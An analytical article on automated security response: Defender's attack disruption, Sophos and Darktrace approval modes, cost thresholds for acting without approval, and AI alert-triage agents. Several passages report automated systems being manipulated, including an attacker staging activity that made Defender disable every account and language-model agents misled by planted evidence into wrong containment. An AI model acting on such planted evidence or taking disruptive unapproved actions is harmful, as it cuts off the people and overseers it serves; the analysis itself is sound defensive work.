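
Customers can exclude accounts, IP addresses and groups of devices from automatic containment. The device-group setting uses the same approval levels as automated investigation, so a company that wants to approve any containment of its trading desk's computers may also have to approve file removals on them. trackr.live recommends that business leaders and the security team agree on the exclusions, since the security team can't decide alone whose work must never stop. But an exclusion also protects an intruder who takes over the excluded account, and attackers most want the accounts of executives and administrators.

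Staff can reverse any automatic action from the incident page or the Action Center. This works well for one wrongly contained laptop but less well for a large mistake, because Prinos and Brush found that they could release contained users only by hand in Microsoft's portal. Whoever does this also needs a working account to sign in.

### Eighteen disabled accounts

Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could use containment to harm the company it protects. He built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attack involving several of them. Once the signals crossed its confidence thresholds, Defender automatically disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator, and the domain became inaccessible. CSO Online reported the test alongside the new isolation feature, but the test concerned account disabling.

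The network was small, and a real attacker would need some access before trying this. But an attacker with that access may have a good reason to try. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, points out that attackers can delay the response to an intrusion by getting administrators' accounts disabled.

Defender's 99% describes its record on activity that mostly came from ordinary users and from attackers trying to avoid detection. It is weak evidence of how Defender would handle attackers who want to be detected, because they can look for the rare patterns that trigger the most damaging response. Language-model agents have a related weakness. When Barnes planted misleading evidence in simulated incidents, three leading models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38–43% of their containment actions. Defender should be harder to fool than those models because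 it correlates many sources, but the attack-like activity in Enriquez's test really occurred on the network, so the sources could all agree.

Defender may not have made a mistake by its own standard. Several accounts were behaving as if an attacker controlled them, and the feature is meant to disable such accounts. A grader might mark most of the 18 actions correct, so precision would remain high even though nobody could sign in. The decisions were dangerous in combination, which a standard applied to each detector hit separately does not measure.

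Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. A spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and even a few extra minutes can help an attacker. The spokesperson recommended targeted exclusions and said customers can reverse automatic actions at any time. This advice is reasonable for most companies because ransomware spreads fast, but it relies on customers to foresee the problem. A company could exclude one emergency administrator account, store its credentials offline and watch it closely, so that someone could still sign in and reverse the automatic actions.

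Enriquez wants limits built into the system, including safeguards based on an account's privileges. For example, Defender could disable ordinary accounts immediately but require approval before disabling a domain's last working administrator account. If an intruder controlled that account, they could keep using it until someone answered the request.

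## Sophos and Darktrace when nobody answers

A team that requires approval for an action must also decide what happens when no approver replies. The software can carry out the action anyway (default to act) or leave it undone (default to wait). Sophos, which runs managed detection and response for other companies, has its customers make this choice in advance. Darktrace sells software that looks for unusual behavior on a company's network and can interrupt it. Its customers decide when the software needs a person's approval, and they can vary this by hour and by device.

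### Sophos's response modes

New Sophos customers choose a response mode during setup. The October 2026 revision of the service contract, *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, defines three modes, one of which has an optional fallback.

| Mode | What Sophos does about an attack | If nobody at the customer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notify Only | Investigates and gives advice | Takes no action |
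| Collaborate | Investigates, then needs written consent to act | Takes no action |
| Collaborate, with the fallback | The same | Acts as it would under Authorize |
| Authorize | Acts, then informs the customer | Has already acted |

Under Collaborate, Sophos can still query machines and collect evidence without consent, so the customer controls containment but not investigation. Sophos' help page *MDR threat response* gives the example of a ransomware attack that begins while the customer's contact is on holiday without a laptop. The contact only has to give permission, and Sophos does the rest. That works if the contact answers the phone and can also send something in writing.

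Under the Collaborate option, the customer can select a checkbox that lets Sophos act if it has made "reasonable attempts" to contact everyone on the customer's list and received no acknowledgment. If the customer leaves it blank, Sophos waits. On a help page for organizations with several sub-estates, Sophos first writes that it will act if it can't reach the contacts, and only then mentions the checkbox. A customer who read only the first sentence could wrongly believe that Sophos would step in by default, but under the contract the fallback applies only if the customer selects it.

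### A call on Saturday morning

Suppose the accountant's laptop starts encrypting files at 02:11 on a Saturday, and the company has chosen Collaborate with the fallback. Sophos has targets, which it does not guarantee, of opening a case within 2 minutes and taking a first step within another 30, by about 02:43. That step can be calling the customer or collecting evidence.

Active ransomware counts as critical, so Sophos phones the customer. According to Sophos' *MDR setup*, it tries each contact in turn until somebody responds. If the IT manager, her deputy and the finance director all sleep through the calls, Sophos can isolate the laptop. The contract doesn't specify how many calls make a reasonable attempt or how long Sophos waits between them. Customers have a duty to try to acknowledge serious cases within 60 minutes, but the end of that period doesn't trigger action by Sophos. A customer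 therefore can't tell from the contract when the laptop would go offline.

The fallback also depends on the difference between acknowledging a call and approving an action. Suppose the deputy picks up at 02:50, says she will find her laptop and call back, and falls asleep again. She has acknowledged the call, so the condition for acting without consent no longer seems to hold, but nobody has given written consent. An analyst might well ring the other contacts again, but the contract leaves that to Sophos's judgment. An older version, in the reseller Chess ICT's 2023 contract for the same service, *Schedule 4.6 (C)*, used a slightly different test and applied the fallback if Sophos received no "response" from the named contacts.

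Less severe cases may never reach the fallback. According to the help page, the fallback starts after Sophos has tried all contacts by phone, but Sophos doesn't phone customers about medium-severity cases, which include isolated suspicious activity without supporting evidence. If Sophos follows both rules, it won't take the action when an email about a medium case goes unanswered, even if the customer selected the checkbox. Some intrusions look like medium cases in their first hour, as in the July 2026 attack that SANS described, where the alerts were rated too low to page anyone.

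Selecting the fallback gives Sophos a lot of authority at once, because it then operates in Authorize mode and can take every action that mode allows. Many of the actions Sophos lists, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or disabling an account, have a matching undo action. The list has no matching undo for deleting a file or terminating a process. A customer can put sensitive devices in a group where Sophos's remote access is off, but this may not prevent Sophos from isolating them, because isolation is a separate action on the list. Bitdefender's managed service divides the authority more finely, listing pre-approved actions one by one, and its permission to block an internet address does not extend to servers.

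The customer bears most of the risk either way. Sophos warns that authorizing changes could interrupt the customer's systems and that refusing them could let an attack get worse. If the customer refuses and the attack does get worse, Sophos accepts no liability. A customer who doesn't answer hasn't refused, but a separate clause releases Sophos from responsibility for communication failures caused by outdated phone numbers or unavailable contacts.

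### Darktrace's two modes

When Darktrace's software decides on a response within the customer's network, it waits for a person's approval in Human Confirmation mode and acts immediately in autonomous mode. According to Darktrace, customers can restrict autonomous action to certain times, devices or kinds of event, and many start with confirmation and switch to autonomous mode within weeks. A company could, for example, require confirmation for servers at all hours and for laptops only while the IT department is at work.

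Other vendors allow something similar. Since 2023, WithSecure customers have been able to schedule automatic device isolation for particular times, such as outside office hours, and to set the risk level that triggers it.

The actions also differ in severity. The mildest blocks one kind of connection, for example by stopping a laptop from reaching shared folders through a particular port. A broader one enforces the device's "pattern of life", allowing only activity that Darktrace considers normal for that device or similar ones. The accountant could keep using email and the payroll system, but her laptop couldn't contact a server it had never used before. The most severe actions block all the device's traffic. Enforcing the pattern of life is less disruptive than blocking all traffic if the alert is false, but an intruder who sticks to the laptop's everyday connections may get through.

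Darktrace often sets a time limit on these actions. In one 2025 intrusion, it restricted a device to its normal behavior for 30 minutes. In the case below, the proposed action was a one-hour block. As with Defender's automatic isolation, somebody has to take over before the action expires.

### A proposal at 06:36

Darktrace (2022) describes an attack on an Asia-Pacific customer whose software was in Human Confirmation mode. Intruders were trying to install XorDDoS, malware that makes a computer take part in attacks on other networks.

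| Time on 15 August | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | First successful login from a suspicious address, lasting about 90 minutes |
| 06:07 | The device downloads a ZIP file from a site that is rare for the network |
| 06:36 | Darktrace proposes blocking the device's outgoing connections for an hour |
| 06:59 | The device downloads the malware |
| 08:54 | The customer quarantines the device by hand |

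Nobody approved the proposal, probably because nobody was at work. The 23 minutes between the proposal and the malware would have been enough for an approver who was awake to respond. Darktrace argues that autonomous mode would have prevented the whole attack, since the block would have stopped the download and given the security team an hour to get online.

The first half of that argument is convincing. The second is weaker, because the one-hour block would have expired at 07:36 and the customer did not act until 08:54. The intruders had been able to log in since midnight, and blocking outgoing connections would not have removed that access, so they could have tried the download again at 07:40. Darktrace might then have blocked the device again, and earlier containment might have woken somebody up, so the attack could still have failed.

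The firewall blocked the malware's attempts to contact its controllers, so the missed approval may have done little harm. Darktrace has described another attack that continued because a customer using confirmation, which Darktrace calls a "starter mode", did not approve the response. These cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is. A vendor of autonomous response has little reason to publish the opposite kind of case, in which an analyst stopped the system from cutting off a healthy server.

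### What two customer accounts can show

A Florida county with more than 165,000 residents let Darktrace apply 66% of its network response actions autonomously, according to Darktrace's *Defending the Frontlines* (2025). The county had a small security team, and its chief information officer wanted a response as fast as the attacks. Darktrace does not report how many of the actions were correct, how many the county reversed, or what happened to the other 34%.

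A share like this may mostly reflect the customer's settings. If a county required confirmation during 40 office hours a week and allowed autonomous action during the other 128, and actions were spread evenly over the week, 76% of them would be autonomous, regardless of how often the software was right.

Darktrace also reports that it handled 58% of incidents autonomously for a municipality in the western United States, saving 4,316 hours of manual response and $196,000 in annual staffing. If the hours are also annual, they equal about two full-time jobs. The 58% isn't comparable to the Florida figure, which counts actions rather than incidents. Neither account measures the losses that autonomous action prevented by stopping attacks or caused by stopping legitimate work.

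The experience of AAA Washington, a motoring and insurance organization, better shows how a customer moves between the modes. *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response* (Nichols, 2022), an article on Darktrace's blog by one of the organization's security analysts, explains that it lacked confidence in its ability to contain an attack at 3 a.m. It still began with human confirmation because it was averse to risk, so during that period Darktrace could not act on a 3 a.m. attack unless someone was awake to approve. Nichols found the proposed actions "extremely accurate" and was pleased that they never included quarantining a device, but gives no counts.

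### When acting is better than waiting

A team can choose a default by comparing the average cost of each. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the extra loss if the team waits during a real attack, and C the cost of a false containment. Waiting costs L if the alert is real and nothing if it is false, so on average it costs pL. Acting costs C if the alert is false, so on average it costs (1 − p)C. It costs nothing extra if the alert is real, because the team would have had to contain the machine anyway. Acting is better when

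pL > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(L + C) > C, so the condition is

p > C / (C + L)

With invented but plausible costs, the threshold differs enormously between a workstation and a server:

| Target | C | L | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | $2,000 | $50,000 | 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4% |
| Server | $200,000 | $50,000 | 200,000 / 250,000, or 80% |

If nobody answers the approval request for the accountant's laptop, the software should isolate it even if the alert is probably false. It should isolate a server without an answer only if the alert is very likely real.

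The 4% threshold looks too low. At the hypothetical company from the shadow trial, 50 of 1,000 workstation alerts, or 5%, were real. That is above the threshold, so by this rule the company should isolate every workstation that raises an alert, with no agent to judge the alerts. It would spend 950 × $2,000 = $1.9 million on false containments to avoid 50 × $50,000 = $2.5 million in losses. No company would do this, because its analysts normally look at an alert long before the loss reaches $50,000. L has to be the loss from waiting as long as the team would really wait for an answer, averaged over all real attacks, including those that some other defense would have stopped.

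C also does not stay at $2,000 if wrongful isolations continue. After the tenth in a week, employees would start asking the IT department to exempt their laptops.

### Faster answers raise the threshold

Suppose the loss from a real attack grows from $5,000 after 5 minutes to $25,000 after half an hour and $50,000 by morning. Then the threshold depends on how fast somebody answers:

| Answer arrives after | L | Threshold, workstation | Threshold, server |
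|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $5,000 | 29% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | $25,000 | 7% | 89% |
| Overnight | $50,000 | 4% | 80% |

A company whose analysts reply within five minutes should almost never let software isolate a server without approval. A company with nobody on call should allow it more readily, although it is also less able to notice a mistake. The table is based on the assumption that the person who eventually answers is right. If she sometimes approves bad proposals or rejects good ones, waiting for her answer is less useful, which strengthens the case for acting immediately.

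Dark Reading's *4 Ways to Handle AI Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* objects that approving every action often takes more staff than an organization can provide, and treats this arrangement mainly as a step in building trust. The calculation suggests using those staff more selectively, mainly for actions with a large C, where it can be worth paying for a night shift.

### How long to wait for an answer

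Software can also ask first and act if it gets no reply, as Sophos does under the fallback. Asking gives a person the chance to stop a mistake but lets a real attack continue in the meantime. If q is the chance that someone answers before the timeout, and D is the damage a real attack does during it, asking first is better than acting at once when

q(1 − p)C > pD

Suppose a server alert is 90% likely to be real, and a real attack would do $10,000 of damage during the 10-minute timeout. Asking for approval then costs 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 on average. But there is a 10% chance that the alert is false, and containing the server by mistake would cost $200,000. At 3 p.m., when there is a 90% chance of an answer, asking saves 0.9 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $18,000 on average in avoided false containment, so the software should ask. At 3 a.m., when the chance of an answer is 10%, asking saves only $2,000,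 so the software should act immediately. The right choice changes with the hour even though the evidence is the same, which is the best argument for setting authority by time of day, as Darktrace and WithSecure allow.

The time of day can change the other numbers too. Isolating a laptop at 3 a.m. usually interrupts nobody, but companies also run backups and maintenance at night, and these can look suspicious to software that looks for unusual behavior. In its first week at AAA Washington, Darktrace flagged a gigabyte of data leaving the backup system every other night for a data center on the East Coast. Nichols presents this as a gap in the team's knowledge of its network and does not call it an attack. A rule that allows any action after 6 p.m. would let the software block such transfers, so a company might let it act alone on laptops at night but exclude the backup system.

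When the timeout ends, the team should count only the loss it can still prevent. In the server example, $10,000 of the $50,000 has already been lost after 10 minutes, so L falls to $40,000 and the threshold for acting rises from 80% to 83%. This effect is small, but it becomes large after several days, when most of the damage has either happened or isn't going to. It is therefore reasonable to let very old requests lapse. Trend Micro cancels them after seven days, the same period Microsoft used for Defender's file removals.

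For a server alert that is only 70% likely to be real, the default should be to wait if nobody answers, however long the timeout. Acting has an expected cost of 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000 and an expected saving of 0.7 × $40,000 = $28,000. Asking is still worthwhile because someone may answer.

### Making a mistake cheaper

A team can lower the threshold by making the action easier to undo. Suppose a server outage costs $25,000 an hour, and C is $200,000 because a mistaken isolation goes unnoticed for eight hours. If the isolation ends automatically after one hour, C falls to $25,000 and the threshold drops from 80% to 33%.

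That overstates the benefit, because a one-hour action also prevents less. If the intruder waits and then continues, as the XorDDoS intruders might have done, the action may save only $10,000 of the $50,000. The threshold is then 25,000 / 35,000, or 71%. Expiring actions work best when the first one also wakes somebody.

Acting without an answer is harder to justify when the action can't be undone. Terminating a database process, for example, may lose work that releasing the server from isolation won't bring back. Sophos's fallback would account for this better if customers could select it for isolation and account disabling but not for deleting files.

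The calculation also reduces the evidence a team needs before it lets software act. Bringing the upper bound on wrongful server isolations down to 1% would take the hypothetical company 25 years. To justify a default to act, it only has to show that p is above 80%. If p were 80% or lower, the chance of 14 correct proposals in a row would be less than 5%, since

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

At one proposal a month, that takes 14 months. But the result is only as reliable as the assumed costs, and it treats one $200,000 outage as no worse than four $50,000 losses. A small company that couldn't survive the outage should demand more evidence. It should also check that p is above 80% for the particular alert, since an agent that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 50% of the time when it reports low confidence.

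### What silence means

An approver's silence doesn't indicate whether an alert is real. Suppose a team receives 100 requests at night, 60 of which concern real attacks, and the approvers sleep through 30% of each kind. They miss 18 real attacks and 12 false alarms, so 60% of the unanswered requests concern real attacks, the same share as among all 100.

An unanswered request could be slightly informative if approvers answered the two kinds of request at different rates. An analyst who glances at a dull request on her phone may ignore it because it looks harmless. But attackers prefer hours when nobody is around. Darktrace cites an analysis by the security company Mandiant in which more than half of ransomware compromises happened outside working hours. A team can measure this by having a reviewer judge the lapsed requests and comparing them with the answered ones. Until then, it should leave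 p unchanged.

The checkbox that the customer selected months earlier authorizes Sophos to isolate the laptop. A lack of response doesn't, since the person may never have seen the request. The fallback therefore has to be an explicit choice, and the customer should revisit it when the people or the servers change.

Attackers can exploit either default. If the agent does nothing when nobody answers, an intruder benefits from striking at night or locking the approvers out of their email. If the agent acts without an answer, an intruder who wants to disrupt the company can imitate an attack on an important machine when nobody is there to object, much as Enriquez did when he got Defender to disable every account on a test network. This second risk adds to C mainly for machines whose isolation would do serious harm, and is another reason to keep waiting as the default for servers.

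### Consent to analysts and consent to software

With a managed service, the customer gives response authority to a company, which decides who or what uses it. In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber, a managed detection and response provider, released an AI agent that contains some attacks by itself. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes the agent's scope as high-confidence identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. In an identity threat, the intruder signs in with a real user's account, so there may be no malicious file to find.

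Blackpoint's authority to lock an account comes from the customer who owns it, and its agent now uses that authority without an analyst deciding each case. The calculation above supports this scope. Someone can quickly restore a wrongly disabled account, while an intruder in a finance manager's mailbox can do expensive damage before anyone wakes up. If C is $1,000 and L is $50,000, the threshold is about 2%, far below what anyone would call "high-confidence". An administrator's account is different because disabling it may also lock out the person who would undo the mistake.

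Whether a customer's permission for human analysts to act also covers software depends first on the contract, and Sophos's wording has changed. In the 2023 contract from Chess ICT, Authorize mode meant that Sophos's security services team responded independently of the customer. The 2024 terms for Sophos's emergency response service, which required customers to choose Authorize, also assigned response actions to that team. Sophos promised Microsoft 365 customers, when describing the modes, that "our experts" would respond on their behalf.

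The October 2026 contract defines a response action as one that Sophos performs "manually or through Sophos's automated systems". Sophos's updates take effect when it posts them, so this definition now applies even to a customer who chose Authorize years ago. On the wording alone, that customer's authorization now covers actions taken by software.

It is harder to argue that every such customer made a decision about software. Some don't care whether a person or software isolates the laptop, as long as it happens quickly and correctly. Others may have accepted Authorize because they expected an experienced person to notice that an apparent attack was a data migration, or to call them before touching the payroll server. Software errors could also spread further than a tired analyst's mistake at one company, because a faulty rule could cause the same mistake at hundreds of companies within minutes.

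For laptops, almost any competent analyst or agent will exceed the 4% threshold, so it matters little which of them acts. For servers, the customer needs to know that p is above 80%, and p depends on who is deciding. Years of good decisions by Sophos's analysts are not evidence that p is above 80% when its software decides.

Sophos (2026) reports that its automated responses arrive 89 seconds after it opens a case, and that all 40,000 customers of its managed detection and response service are on the same AI-based operating model. Analysts set limits on what the software can do and make the high-stakes decisions themselves. The 89-second figure covers only cases that the AI has authority to resolve, and Sophos publishes no count of wrongful actions with it. The contract's definition of a response action also includes notifying the customer and querying a machine, so if the announcement uses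 the same definition, some of these responses may have done nothing to contain a threat. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, considers governance and customer trust the real test of the operating model.

The response modes also govern only response actions, not whether software can close a case. Sophos says its AI handles 52% of cases from start to finish, including closing them, without needing a person. A customer on Notify Only, which doesn't let Sophos isolate even a laptop, can't use the modes to prevent this. In Canale's simulation, wrongly closed alerts were the errors that nobody noticed.

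Small companies may be even further from the decision. Many buy security through a managed service provider, a contractor that runs their IT. Sophos makes that contractor solely responsible for obtaining its clients' consent. The contractor also chooses the response mode and receives the calls. If software locks the accountant's account at 02:13, her employer may be relying on a choice its contractor made when the contract still described a team of analysts.

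## Alert triage agents measured against human analysts

Security teams often let software close false alarms before they let it contain an attack, mainly because people can't read all the alerts. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on blocking attacks, a typical company's security operations center may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, and more than half of them are false positives. At five minutes each, reading all of them would take about 1,400 hours, or a full week's work for 35 analysts.

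Few companies have enough analysts to examine every alert closely, so some alerts already get little attention. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alert or skim the queue by severity. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a triage agent, cites the breach of the retailer Target, where security products raised alerts that were overlooked among many others. An agent that reads every alert may miss some attacks and still do better than the analysts it relieves.

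Closing an alert also doesn't interrupt anyone's work. There is plenty of data to learn from, because analysts record a decision on every alert they handle but isolate relatively few machines.

These reasons make closing alerts easy to delegate, but they don't make it safe. A closed alert may get no further review, so an agent ought to investigate harder before closing one than before escalating it to an analyst. But the five language-model approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing. Asking a model to check its own work didn't help. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

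### Charlotte AI's 98%

CrowdStrike sells security software and runs a managed detection and response service called Falcon Complete. On 13 February 2025 it released Charlotte AI Detection Triage, an agent that judges whether a new alert is a true or false positive, prioritizes it and recommends what to do next. The company trained the agent on millions of decisions by Falcon Complete's analysts and reported that it agreed with their triage decisions more than 98% of the time (CrowdStrike, 2025).

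The press release from CrowdStrike (2025) on the same day calls this figure "accuracy", and a footnote explains that it means matching the analysts' decisions. It is therefore an agreement rate, and CrowdStrike has kept repeating it while the agent's work has expanded:

| Date | Reported figure | Alerts covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Over 98% | Computers and servers |
| December 2025 | Over 98% | Computers and servers, user identities, cloud services |
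| After CrowdStrike's September 2026 conference | Over 98% | Alerts from CrowdStrike's own products |

The agent may well have handled the new kinds of alert as well as the old ones, but readers can't tell from a pooled figure. CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 2 September that several agents could now investigate one attack together, but it gave no new agreement figure.

CrowdStrike estimates that the agent saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average, allowing five minutes for each alert. That implies about 480 alerts a week for the average customer. At 98% agreement, the agent and the analysts would disagree on roughly 10 of them.

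Analysts lose less than an hour if all 10 are false alarms that the agent escalated, but the customer has a serious problem if some are attacks that it closed. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the split between these two errors, the number of alerts in the comparison or the share that were attacks, so nobody outside the company can calculate kappa or a missed-attack rate. An average company is very unlikely to have ten missed attacks a week, but one a month is quite possible and would lower the agreement rate by only 0.05 percentage points at about 2,000 alerts a month.

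The analysts' decisions also may not be independent of the agent's. Falcon Complete's analysts supplied the training data and set the standard for judging the agent. They also review and score its decisions in their daily work (CrowdStrike, 2025), which is a good way to catch mistakes after release. But if any of these cases enter the comparison, the analysts may have seen the agent's verdict before reaching their own. In Bono's phishing experiment, a wrong "not malicious" verdict greatly increased the number of attacks analysts missed. CrowdStrike does not say whether its analysts decided before seeing the agent's verdict.

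### Bounded autonomy

CrowdStrike uses the term "bounded autonomy" for letting the customer decide what the agent may do alone. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, a 2025 data sheet, says users define "what gets automated, when, and under what conditions". Since the agent gives a confidence level with each verdict, a customer can combine that level with the type of alert. The hypothetical company from the shadow trial might choose these rules:

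| Alert | Agent's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, staff laptop | False positive, high confidence | The agent closes it |
| Low severity, staff laptop | False positive, medium confidence | An analyst reviews it |
| Any severity, server | Any verdict | An analyst reviews it |
| Possible ransomware, staff laptop | True positive, high confidence | The agent escalates it and pages the analyst on call |

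Under these rules, the agent has some authority to close alerts but none to contain an attack. CrowdStrike's current product page, *Charlotte AI*, states that the product takes no automated response actions by default. Its ready-made agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations until an authorized person at the customer configures them to do more. The customer can then choose a level of autonomy for each workflow, from requiring approval for each action to fully autonomous execution.

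Microsoft turns attack disruption on by default and decides itself when a detector is good enough to act. CrowdStrike gives customers more control, but they need more detailed evidence to use it well. For example, a customer that lets the agent close laptop alerts at high confidence needs to know how often those closures are wrong, and a single error rate for all alerts at all confidence levels doesn't help much. The customer could find out by running the agent on several thousand old alerts with known outcomes.

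Using an agent may also change the alerts a customer receives. CrowdStrike argues that teams have always had to choose between sensitive detectors that raise many false alarms and quieter ones that miss subtle attacks. It says "that constraint disappears" if an agent can triage accurately at almost unlimited scale, and teams can then make their detectors more sensitive.

The constraint weakens but doesn't disappear. Suppose the company has 480 alerts a week, 10 of them real, and the agent wrongly escalates 2% of the harmless ones, or about 9. More sensitive detectors might raise 4,800 alerts and catch 12 attacks. The same agent would wrongly escalate about 96 of those alerts, giving analysts more false alarms to read. The two extra attacks would also leave the faintest traces, so the agent would be more likely to close them by mistake. Its record on the old alerts would be little help in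 predicting how it would judge them.

### Six months of automatic closures at Sophos

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette's *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) gives a better account of what happens when software closes alerts in a working SOC. Turcotte and Labrèche work for Sophos, which used the AACT system in its managed detection and response service.

AACT is a gradient-boosting classifier, not a language model, and it doesn't investigate alerts. It combines the results of many small decision trees into a score that estimates how likely an analyst would be to add the alert to an investigation, which at Sophos means that the alert deserves further review and a report to the customer. If the score is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert before any analyst sees it. The remaining alerts go into the queue in order of priority.

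The classifier relies mostly on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Suppose Sophos receives an alert about an unusual sign-in by the accountant. If analysts investigated only 2 of the last 200 such alerts at her company, and none that involved her account, the score will probably be low and AACT will close the alert. If an analyst marked another alert about her account as malicious an hour ago, the score rises and a person will probably see the new alert.

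Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million live alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%, where a false negative is an alert that AACT closed but analysts should have investigated.

Sophos measured AACT's errors by sending analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. The sample gave every category of alert equal weight so that common kinds did not crowd out rare ones. This sampling revealed some of the wrongly closed alerts, whereas such alerts left no trace in Canale's simulation. Sophos also excluded AACT's own closures from its training data so that the classifier would not learn to repeat its mistakes.

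A customer of any triage agent could use the same sampling method. If the hypothetical company's agent closes 300 alerts a week, analysts could judge a random 15 of them without seeing the agent's verdict. After 20 weeks they would have checked 300 closures. Even if every one was correct, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or three wrongly closed alerts a week. A provider with many customers can get a much tighter limit on the error rate in the same time.

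### What the 1.36% could mean

The false negative rate is usually the share of alerts worth investigating that the system missed. In the Sophos dataset, analysts investigated about 13% of all alerts. If the same share applies to the 3.1 million alerts, about 420,000 were worth investigating, and AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of them, or roughly 220 a week across all customers.

But the sample consisted of alerts that AACT was going to close, so the 1.36% could instead be the share of closures that were wrong. In that case, AACT would have wrongly closed about 26,000 alerts, or 1,000 a week. Turcotte and colleagues report fewer than one error a week per customer, which fits either reading if Sophos had enough customers. They don't give the sample size or say whether they corrected the rate for the extra weight given to rare categories.

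Most of these errors did little harm, because an intrusion often sets off several alerts. In all but two cases, the same security event raised another alert that AACT classified correctly. If AACT closes the alert about the accountant's sign-in but leaves open the one about a password-stealing program on her laptop, an analyst will still find the intruder. Two missed events in six months is few for a service that handles millions of alerts. The count may be incomplete, though, since an intrusion that raised only one alert would remain unknown if AACT closed that alert, the sample skipped it and nobody reported the intrusion later.

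Both missed events occurred because analysts had mislabeled alerts. The main weakness of a system that copies people is that it also copies their mistakes. Turcotte and colleagues considered whether an attacker could exploit this by repeating harmless-looking activity until analysts got used to dismissing it. They rate the risk as low because a sophisticated attacker would more likely try to avoid raising alerts at all. Sophos's experts accepted the error rate partly because analysts also make more mistakes as their queue grows.

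AACT may also handle new kinds of alert poorly. If a customer has never had a certain kind of alert before, AACT sets that kind's past investigation rate for the customer to zero, the same value as for a kind that analysts always dismiss. Only other inputs, such as how long ago the customer last had this kind of alert and how analysts treat it at other companies, can distinguish the two cases.

### Why 87% can be safer than 98%

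In tests on past alerts, with a threshold of 0.5, AACT matched the analysts' decisions on only 87% of alerts. At that threshold it would have missed about 22% of the alerts worth investigating. With a stricter threshold for closing, it removed 34% of the same alerts from the queue and missed only 1.5% of those worth investigating. (These tests left out the easy alerts that AACT had already closed in live use.)

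A company deciding whether to let an agent close alerts should ask how many attacks it would miss at the chosen setting, which overall agreement with analysts doesn't measure. An agent with 98% agreement can be a bad choice if its few mistakes are mostly missed attacks. Even with mediocre overall agreement, an agent can be a good choice for closing the easiest third of the alerts.

Charlotte AI's error rate probably varies between customers. AACT's predictions depended most on how often analysts had investigated the same kind of alert at the same customer. A network scan, for example, may be routine at a company that runs its own scanners but alarming elsewhere.

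Unlike AACT, a language model can investigate an alert that has no useful history, but it isn't always better at closing alerts. AACT's developers tested it on data from the same simulated Austrian networks that Tsegai and colleagues used to test language-model approaches. AACT missed 9% of the attack alerts, far fewer than the five ordinary approaches Tsegai and colleagues tested, but more than the agent they redesigned. The samples differed, and AACT had the advantage of learning the right answers to earlier alerts within 16 minutes. Still, a company with years of analysts' decisions may get good results from a much simpler system than a language-model agent.

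### Good at closing, untested at containing

AACT's record is a poor reason to let it isolate machines. In the Sophos dataset, it left 474,034 alerts for analysts, who investigated 161,886 (34%) of them. That is a good result for a system meant to shorten the queue, but if Sophos had isolated a machine for every alert AACT left open, about two thirds of the isolations would have followed alerts that no analyst thought worth investigating.

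A higher threshold would help. At 0.5, analysts investigated about 79% of the alerts that AACT flagged. This is still far below the 99% precision that Microsoft says it requires for containment, and an investigation doesn't always lead to containment. To use the same score for both closing and containment, a company would need a threshold near the bottom for closing and another near the top for containment, with analysts handling everything in between. It would also have to test the two thresholds separately, because thousands of correct closures show that low scores are reliable but are almost no evidence that high ones are. A high agreement rate is also weak evidence about high scores if it comes mostly from harmless alerts.

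### From verdict to action

An agent can correctly identify an attack and still choose the wrong response. Suppose ransomware on an accountant's laptop is encrypting files on a shared server, and the first alert comes from the server. The agent correctly concludes that an attack is under way and isolates the server. This protects the remaining files, but nobody in the company can use the server any more, and the ransomware can still encrypt files on other servers. An experienced analyst would trace the changes to the laptop and isolate it instead.

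Besides choosing a target, the agent has to decide how much to contain and when. If the intruder is also using the accountant's password from another computer, isolating her laptop is not enough. If the intruder has stolen two accounts and the agent disables the first immediately after finding it, the intruder learns that somebody is watching and may switch to the second. Waiting ten minutes to find both accounts might be better, unless the intruder is already copying customer data.

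Each judgment adds a chance of error. Suppose an agent's "attack" verdicts are right 98% of the time. When the verdict is right, it picks the right target 95% of the time. It then chooses a suitable scope in 90% of cases and a suitable moment in 95%, if everything before was right. The whole decision is right in

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

of cases. These percentages are invented, but research suggests that the gap is real. The models in Barnes's simulations, for example, recognized the real threat but often took wrong containment actions too. *Cutting the Fuse* describes a similar problem with systems that trace an attack through a computer's records. They may identify the attack correctly but list thousands of files, processes and connections, without telling analysts which ones to block.

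An agent's record of correct verdicts is most useful as evidence when a person has already made the other choices about the response. For example, the rule "isolate a staff laptop when ransomware is running on it" fixes the target, the action and the timing. The agent only has to decide whether ransomware is running on that laptop, so its precision on such alerts is most of the evidence the company needs before letting the agent apply the rule. The company also needs to know what isolation would disrupt, which it can learn from drills that don't involve the agent.

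CrowdStrike's customers can build rules in which Charlotte AI's verdict on an alert triggers a response the customer chose in advance. At launch, the company described using the agent's output in automated workflows, including ones that isolate a machine. Cristian Rodriguez, a CrowdStrike executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), says faster triage speeds up responses such as isolating compromised systems.

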